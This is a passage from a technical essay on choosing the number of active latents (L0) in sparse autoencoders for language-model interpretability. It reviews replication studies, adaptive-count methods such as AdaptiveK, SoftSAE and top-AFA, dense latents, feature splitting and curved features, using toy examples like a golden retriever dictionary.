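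The same SAEs give a reason to doubt the decoder similarity score. Without the penalty, the score fell from 0.043 at an L0 of 40 to 0.035 at 320, which is what random directions would give in 512 dimensions. By this score, the SAEs improved as L0 approached two thirds of the number of dimensions, although hardly any of their latents replicated. Many decoder directions may have stayed near their random starting points. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that most directions in one Gemma SAE were still close to their starting points after 5% of training, when the SAE already explained 80% of the variance. Measuring how far latents move during training would show whether directions that stay near their starting points also lower the score in the Gemma and Llama sweeps.

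Similarity between neighbouring latents may not be a fault. Lim and colleagues expected isolated latents to be the most stable, but found that latents with close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur. The matches were usually genuine, because a stable latent and its counterpart tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The decoder similarity score penalises an SAE for having latents with close neighbours.

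Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a split-half study by varying the data. They compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match was 2% after training on 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. The match figures may overstate replication because the SAEs seem to have started from the same weights. Two of the three example pairs in the paper occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be extremely unlikely.

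### Stable mistakes and unstable features

Shared starting weights may already have misled researchers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this helps explain another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

Independent runs can converge to the same wrong solution. In the earlier two-feature example, every run that reaches the lowest error learns the same mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the runs match one another perfectly. The mixed latent's similarity with $f_1$ is about 0.83, so it would also count as a match for the true feature at a threshold of 0.7.

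More data won't correct the error caused by setting L0 too low. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same directions if training succeeds and the objective has only one best dictionary. If L0 is too low, the directions in that dictionary can be mixtures of features. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable kind on GPT-2, but their F1 scores on SynthSAEBench were well below those of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

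Correct features can also fail to replicate. If a network has more features than an SAE has latents, two runs may correctly learn different subsets of them. Gerasimov and colleagues found another cause using synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though different runs found similar subspaces for them. Unstable latents on GPT-2 also occupied much the same subspace from run to run, so some of them may be different descriptions of the same part of the activation.

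Whether two latents match also depends on whether we compare their directions or their activity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that the two comparisons can give opposite results even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. For example, two latents might have the same direction but respond to different inputs. Two features that always occur together in fixed proportions can also give latents with identical activity and perpendicular directions. One SAE could use a single latent for that pair of features and another could use two, so their L0 values would differ although all three latents are active on the same inputs.

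The share of stable latents also counts every latent equally, however often it is active. On GPT-2 at an L0 of 64, the average stable latent was active on 0.44% of tokens and the average unstable one on 0.18%. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents of each kind gives about 38 stable and three unstable latents active on a typical token. The other 23 have intermediate stability. Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

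Researchers could base a replication rule for L0 on this count of stable active latents, raising $k$ to see whether the count levels off. A plateau would suggest that the extra latents no longer represent anything reproducible, although the count would still include any mixtures that every run learns.

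## Whether one number can fit every input and every level of detail

Most of the methods so far estimate a single average L0, which can be correct even if it is far from the right number for every input. Suppose half of all tokens contain 5 features and the other half contain 45, so the true average L0 is 25. A TopK SAE with $k = 25$ then activates 20 too many latents on each simple token and 20 too few on each complex one.

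In BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the number of active latents varies between inputs, but only as a result of how many latents pass their thresholds. Newer designs explicitly set the number for each input.

### Letting each input set its own count

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, assume that complex text needs more latents. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate passages of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10 on vocabulary, sentence structure, density of ideas and three other aspects of complexity. A linear regression then learned to predict the overall rating from the activation at the passage's last token. In Gemma 2 2B, the predictions had a correlation of up to 0.81 with the ratings. The predicted score $c$ sets the number of active latents:

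$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+e^{-6(c/10-0.5)}}.$$

With limits of 20 and 320, a score of 1 gives 45 latents, a score of 5 gives 170 and a score of 9 gives 295.

At the same average L0, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other kinds of SAE. All of these SAEs were trained on only 250,000 activations, one per passage, so the advantage may not carry over to ordinary training runs, which use hundreds of millions.

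The average $k$ on Gemma 2 2B was 214, close to the L0 of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's BatchTopK SAEs had their lowest decoder similarity score on layer 12 of the same model. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the regression only ranks texts by complexity, and the experimenter chooses how many latents to assign to each level of complexity. When Yao and colleagues raised the upper limit from 320 to 480 and then 640, the average rose to 313 and 415, about two thirds of the limit each time. Replacing the S-shaped formula with an exponential one lowered the average to 144, and the variance explained fell only from 80% to 78%.

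The ratings also describe whole passages, whereas L0 counts features on single tokens. So the word "the" in a difficult physics paper may get nearly as many latents as a technical term, although it probably carries fewer features.

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) sets the number of latents for each input without ratings, using a small second network that takes the activation and outputs a number $\hat k$. During training, the SAE multiplies its latents by weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $\hat k$. The weights change smoothly, so the second network can learn from the reconstruction error whether an input needs more latents. Towards the end of training, an ordinary TopK step with $k = \hat k$ replaces the weights.

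The resulting counts look sensible on image data. A bird against a plain background got few latents, while pictures with several objects or written text got many. But the counts don't depend only on content. Covering part of a picture with a black rectangle lowered the count less than blurring it did, apparently because the network treated the rectangle's sharp edges as information.

SoftSAE still requires the user to choose the average number of active latents. A penalty applies when the mean of $\hat k$ exceeds a target, and no input may have more than twice the target. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, targets of 20, 80 and 320 gave average L0 values of 18, 74 and 302. SoftSAE could have used far fewer latents than the target, but it used about 90% or more of the target each time, so there is no sign that it ran out of features to describe. This is only weak evidence against a true L0 below 300,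 because extra latents reduce the reconstruction error even on pure noise.

SoftSAE explained slightly less variance than TopK at all five targets tested, but it had less feature absorption at four of them. Adapting the number of active latents may therefore improve the latents without improving reconstruction.

### Counting by length

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to derive the count from the activation's length. If $x = \sum_i c_i v_i$ with unit directions $v_i$, then

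$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} c_ic_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The second sum is small when the directions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of the activation is close to the sum of the squared strengths. This estimate is called approximate feature activation. The top-AFA SAE sorts its latents by strength and adds them in that order until their combined length best matches the activation's. An extra loss term also brings the two lengths closer during training.

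Their proof bounds the second sum by $\mu(n-1)$ times the first, where $\mu$ is the coherence and $n$ is the dictionary size. This bound is too loose to be of much use in practice. They used 12,288 latents for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, so $\mu$ is at least 0.035 and the factor is at least 429. The second sum is typically much smaller than the bound allows, because positive and negative overlaps cancel. For 100 features of strength 1 in random directions, the squared length would usually be within about 5% of 100.

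A more serious problem is that an activation's length doesn't determine how many features are active. If every active feature had strength 1, the squared length would approximately equal the number of active features, as Lee and colleagues note. If strengths can vary, a squared length of 100 could come from one feature of strength 10, four of strength 5 or a hundred of strength 1, and nothing in the loss favours the combinations with fewer features.

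That may explain why top-AFA used between 2,037 and 2,104 latents per input on three layers of GPT-2 Small, far more than the number of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say this L0 is much higher than most people consider practical. Top-AFA reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but an ordinary TopK SAE did about as well with 1,024 latents per input. The number of latents top-AFA used also depended on the weight of the extra loss term. On layer 6, the smallest weight lowered the average to 315, but the error was five times that of a TopK SAE that used 256.

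| Method | Setting the user chooses | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveK, Gemma 2 2B | Upper limit from 320 to 640 | 214 to 415 |
| SoftSAE, Gemma 2 2B | Target from 20 to 320 | 18 to 302 |
| Top-AFA, GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Loss weight from 1/128 to 1/16 | 315 to 2,344 |

All three methods therefore replace $k$ with another setting that can change the average number of active latents just as freely. They could still be right about which inputs need more latents. None of the three papers compares its counts with those of another adaptive method, but it would be easy to run all three on the same tokens and check whether they rank the tokens in the same order by number of active latents. The rankings might differ, since one method ranks tokens by the difficulty of the passage, another by how much extra latents reduce the error, and the third by how the activation's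 length is spread over the latents.

### When some latents need a higher L0 and others a lower one

Even on a single kind of input, an L0 that suits one latent may not suit another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B onto the decoder directions of four BatchTopK SAEs and plotted the distribution of the projections. A wide peak around zero is a sign of mixing. The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. It was narrowest at 750, but a separate hump of large projections also appeared there.

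One proposed explanation for the hump is that, at an L0 of 750, some latents have become cleaner while others have become more mixed. L0 would then be too high for some latents and too low for others. The plot pools all latents, so it can't show which ones improved or confirm that the hump comes from mixing. But the explanation is plausible, because a trained BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to every latent.

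The average L0 can be correct even when individual latents are active on the wrong inputs. In a hypothetical example, features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, so the true L0 is 0.2. Latent A receives a value of 10 when its feature is present, but interference gives it a value of 4 on another 10% of inputs. Latent B receives a value of 3 when its feature is present and less than 1 otherwise. With a shared threshold of 3.5, latent A is active on 20% of inputs, half of them wrongly, and latent B is never active, so the measured L0 is also 0.2. Separate thresholds of 5 for A and 2 for B, which a JumpReLU SAE could learn, would correct both latents without changing L0.

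Matching the true L0 is therefore a weaker achievement than it sounds, because the errors of individual latents can cancel in the total.

### Dense latents

Some latents are active so often that sparsity may not describe them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers regarded such latents as a training fault, and some added penalties to remove them.

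To test this view, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense latents came back. Dense latents therefore arise from a particular part of the activations and not only from the training method.

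This doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature. If a dense latent were a blend of several common sparse features, removing its direction would remove part of those features, and the blend might not return. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be such blends.

Sun and colleagues' better evidence comes from what particular dense latents do. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One pair in layer 25 closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing it made the model more certain. A model plausibly needs such information on every token. But they explain less than half of the dense latents.

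Dense latents often come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. Such a pair represents a single quantity, with one latent active when the quantity is far enough above a midpoint and the other when it is far enough below. Every token has a value for this quantity, but the pair's average contribution to L0 depends on the activation threshold. For example, if the quantity is spread evenly between −1 and 1, one or the other latent is active on 80% of tokens when both thresholds are 0.2, but on only 50% when they are 0.5.

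Layer 25 has 21 dense latents that promote or suppress a letter, which is a fifth of its dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents in total. Together they account for at least ten active latents on an average token, so an SAE with an L0 of 10 would have no room for any others.

A few dense latents also seem to change meaning with context. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Experimenters steered the model with pairs like this, and a language model classified each output by which latent's examples it fitted. It labeled 2% to 5% of outputs unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If one direction can represent different things in different texts, counting active directions doesn't determine how many concepts the model is representing.

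### The golden retriever

The count also depends on how finely we divide the concepts. Suppose a network represents "dog", "retriever" and "golden" by three perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present. A beagle is dog, a black labrador is dog + retriever, a golden retriever is dog + retriever + golden, and a gold ring is just golden. The four occur equally often. Ignoring bias terms, five dictionaries describe them as follows:

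| Directions in the dictionary | Active on golden retriever | Average L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| dog; golden | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| dog; retriever; golden | 3 | 1.75 | 0 |
| dog; dog + retriever; golden | 2 | 1.25 | 0 |
| One for each of the four | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A golden retriever can have one, two or three active latents in a dictionary with perfect reconstruction. The last row is a small example of the unlimited dictionary that gives every input its own latent. The third and fourth rows are more troubling. Both dictionaries have three latents and no error, but their L0 values are 1.75 and 1.25, so fixing the dictionary size doesn't determine the number of active latents.

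More varied data could decide between them. If "retriever" were sometimes stronger than "dog", the fourth dictionary would need a negative amount of "dog" to reconstruct those inputs, which SAEs don't allow. If the two strengths always matched, both dictionaries would fit the activations equally well. We would then have to study what later layers do, for instance whether they ever respond to "dog" separately from "retriever".

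Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined how real dictionaries change with size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By "canonical" they mean a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

Some latents from a larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 did noticeably worse on text where that latent was active. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE increased L0 and usually reduced the error. Other latents were finer versions of existing ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Replacing the coarser latents with these reduced L0 on average.

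Both changes happen as a dictionary grows, and their effects on L0 roughly cancel. With the same L1 penalty, L0 rose from 35 at 768 latents to 44 at 6,144, then stayed between 42 and 44 up to 98,304. This plateau should not be read as the true L0, because the error kept falling and the latents kept changing, so similar L0 values came from different sets of latents at different dictionary sizes.

Leask and colleagues also found that some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. In their illustration, three colours and three shapes can be represented by either six latents with two active at a time, or nine latents such as "blue square" with one active at a time. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the SAEs. The second SAE represented each direction with about four latents. The direction for Albert Einstein,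 for instance, broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E.

A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore meaningful, but they explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. Much of "Einstein" may be a separate direction that lies close to "scientist". The experiment also doesn't show whether the network builds Einstein from parts or the SAE merged separate features to use fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues think the SAE is the more likely cause. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size that best suits the task.

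### Curves and surfaces

Some concepts may not fit the form assumed so far, in which each feature is a direction with a strength. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work by Joshua Engels and others, in which a group of GPT-2 latents traces out a loop for the days of the week. Seven points on a circle lie in a plane, so describing a day takes two coordinates, but a dictionary with one direction per day needs only one active latent.

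The counts differ more when the position on the circle can vary continuously, like that of a clock hand. A single number, the angle, specifies the point. A finite dictionary needs two active latents to reconstruct almost every point exactly, but a large dictionary can closely approximate each point with one. We could defend either one or two as the number of active features.

The gap can be larger if the curve bends through more dimensions. Consider the points

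$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t).$$

One number $t$ still determines the position on the curve. Any three latents span at most a three-dimensional subspace, which this curve meets at no more than four points. A finite dictionary has finitely many sets of three latents, so nearly every point on the curve needs four active latents for an exact reconstruction. The same problem arises on a surface, where two or more numbers determine the position.

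This matters for SoftSAE because Stępień and colleagues justify a variable count by the number of ways the data can vary near each input. On this curve that number is 1, but a linear decoder needs 4 latents. The choice between 1 and 4 depends on whether we want to count what varies or the directions used to represent it. One loop of weekdays is little evidence of how common such features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their claims to features that are directions. If most features are directions, curved ones would make the total only slightly less definite.

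### Correct for a given dictionary

Defenders of a correct L0 can accept most of this and say that the right L0 depends on dictionary size, just as the number of towns that belong on a map depends on its scale. An L0 can still be wrong for a given dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 latents for 50 features, the best L0 was 7.6 instead of 11, and the latents got worse at higher or lower values.

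The dog example supports this reply because it shows that some counts are wrong even if people disagree over how to count a golden retriever. If the SAE has only three latents, with one active per input and again no bias terms, it reaches its lowest possible error by giving the golden retriever and the gold ring a latent each and making the beagle and the labrador share the third. The SAE then rebuilds a beagle as 0.72 of "dog" plus 0.45 of "retriever". That is a mistake whether the correct L0 is 1.25 or 1.75, and we can measure it without deciding between them.

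The reply is harder to apply to a language model such as Gemma, because nobody knows which features belong in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, or whether two equally good dictionaries of that size would have the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the best L0 to be lower for narrower SAEs. Repeating their sweep at several dictionary sizes would test this. If the best value rose smoothly with size, researchers could at least look up a reasonable L0 for their dictionary size. If it varied erratically, even an L0 chosen for one size would be hard to defend.
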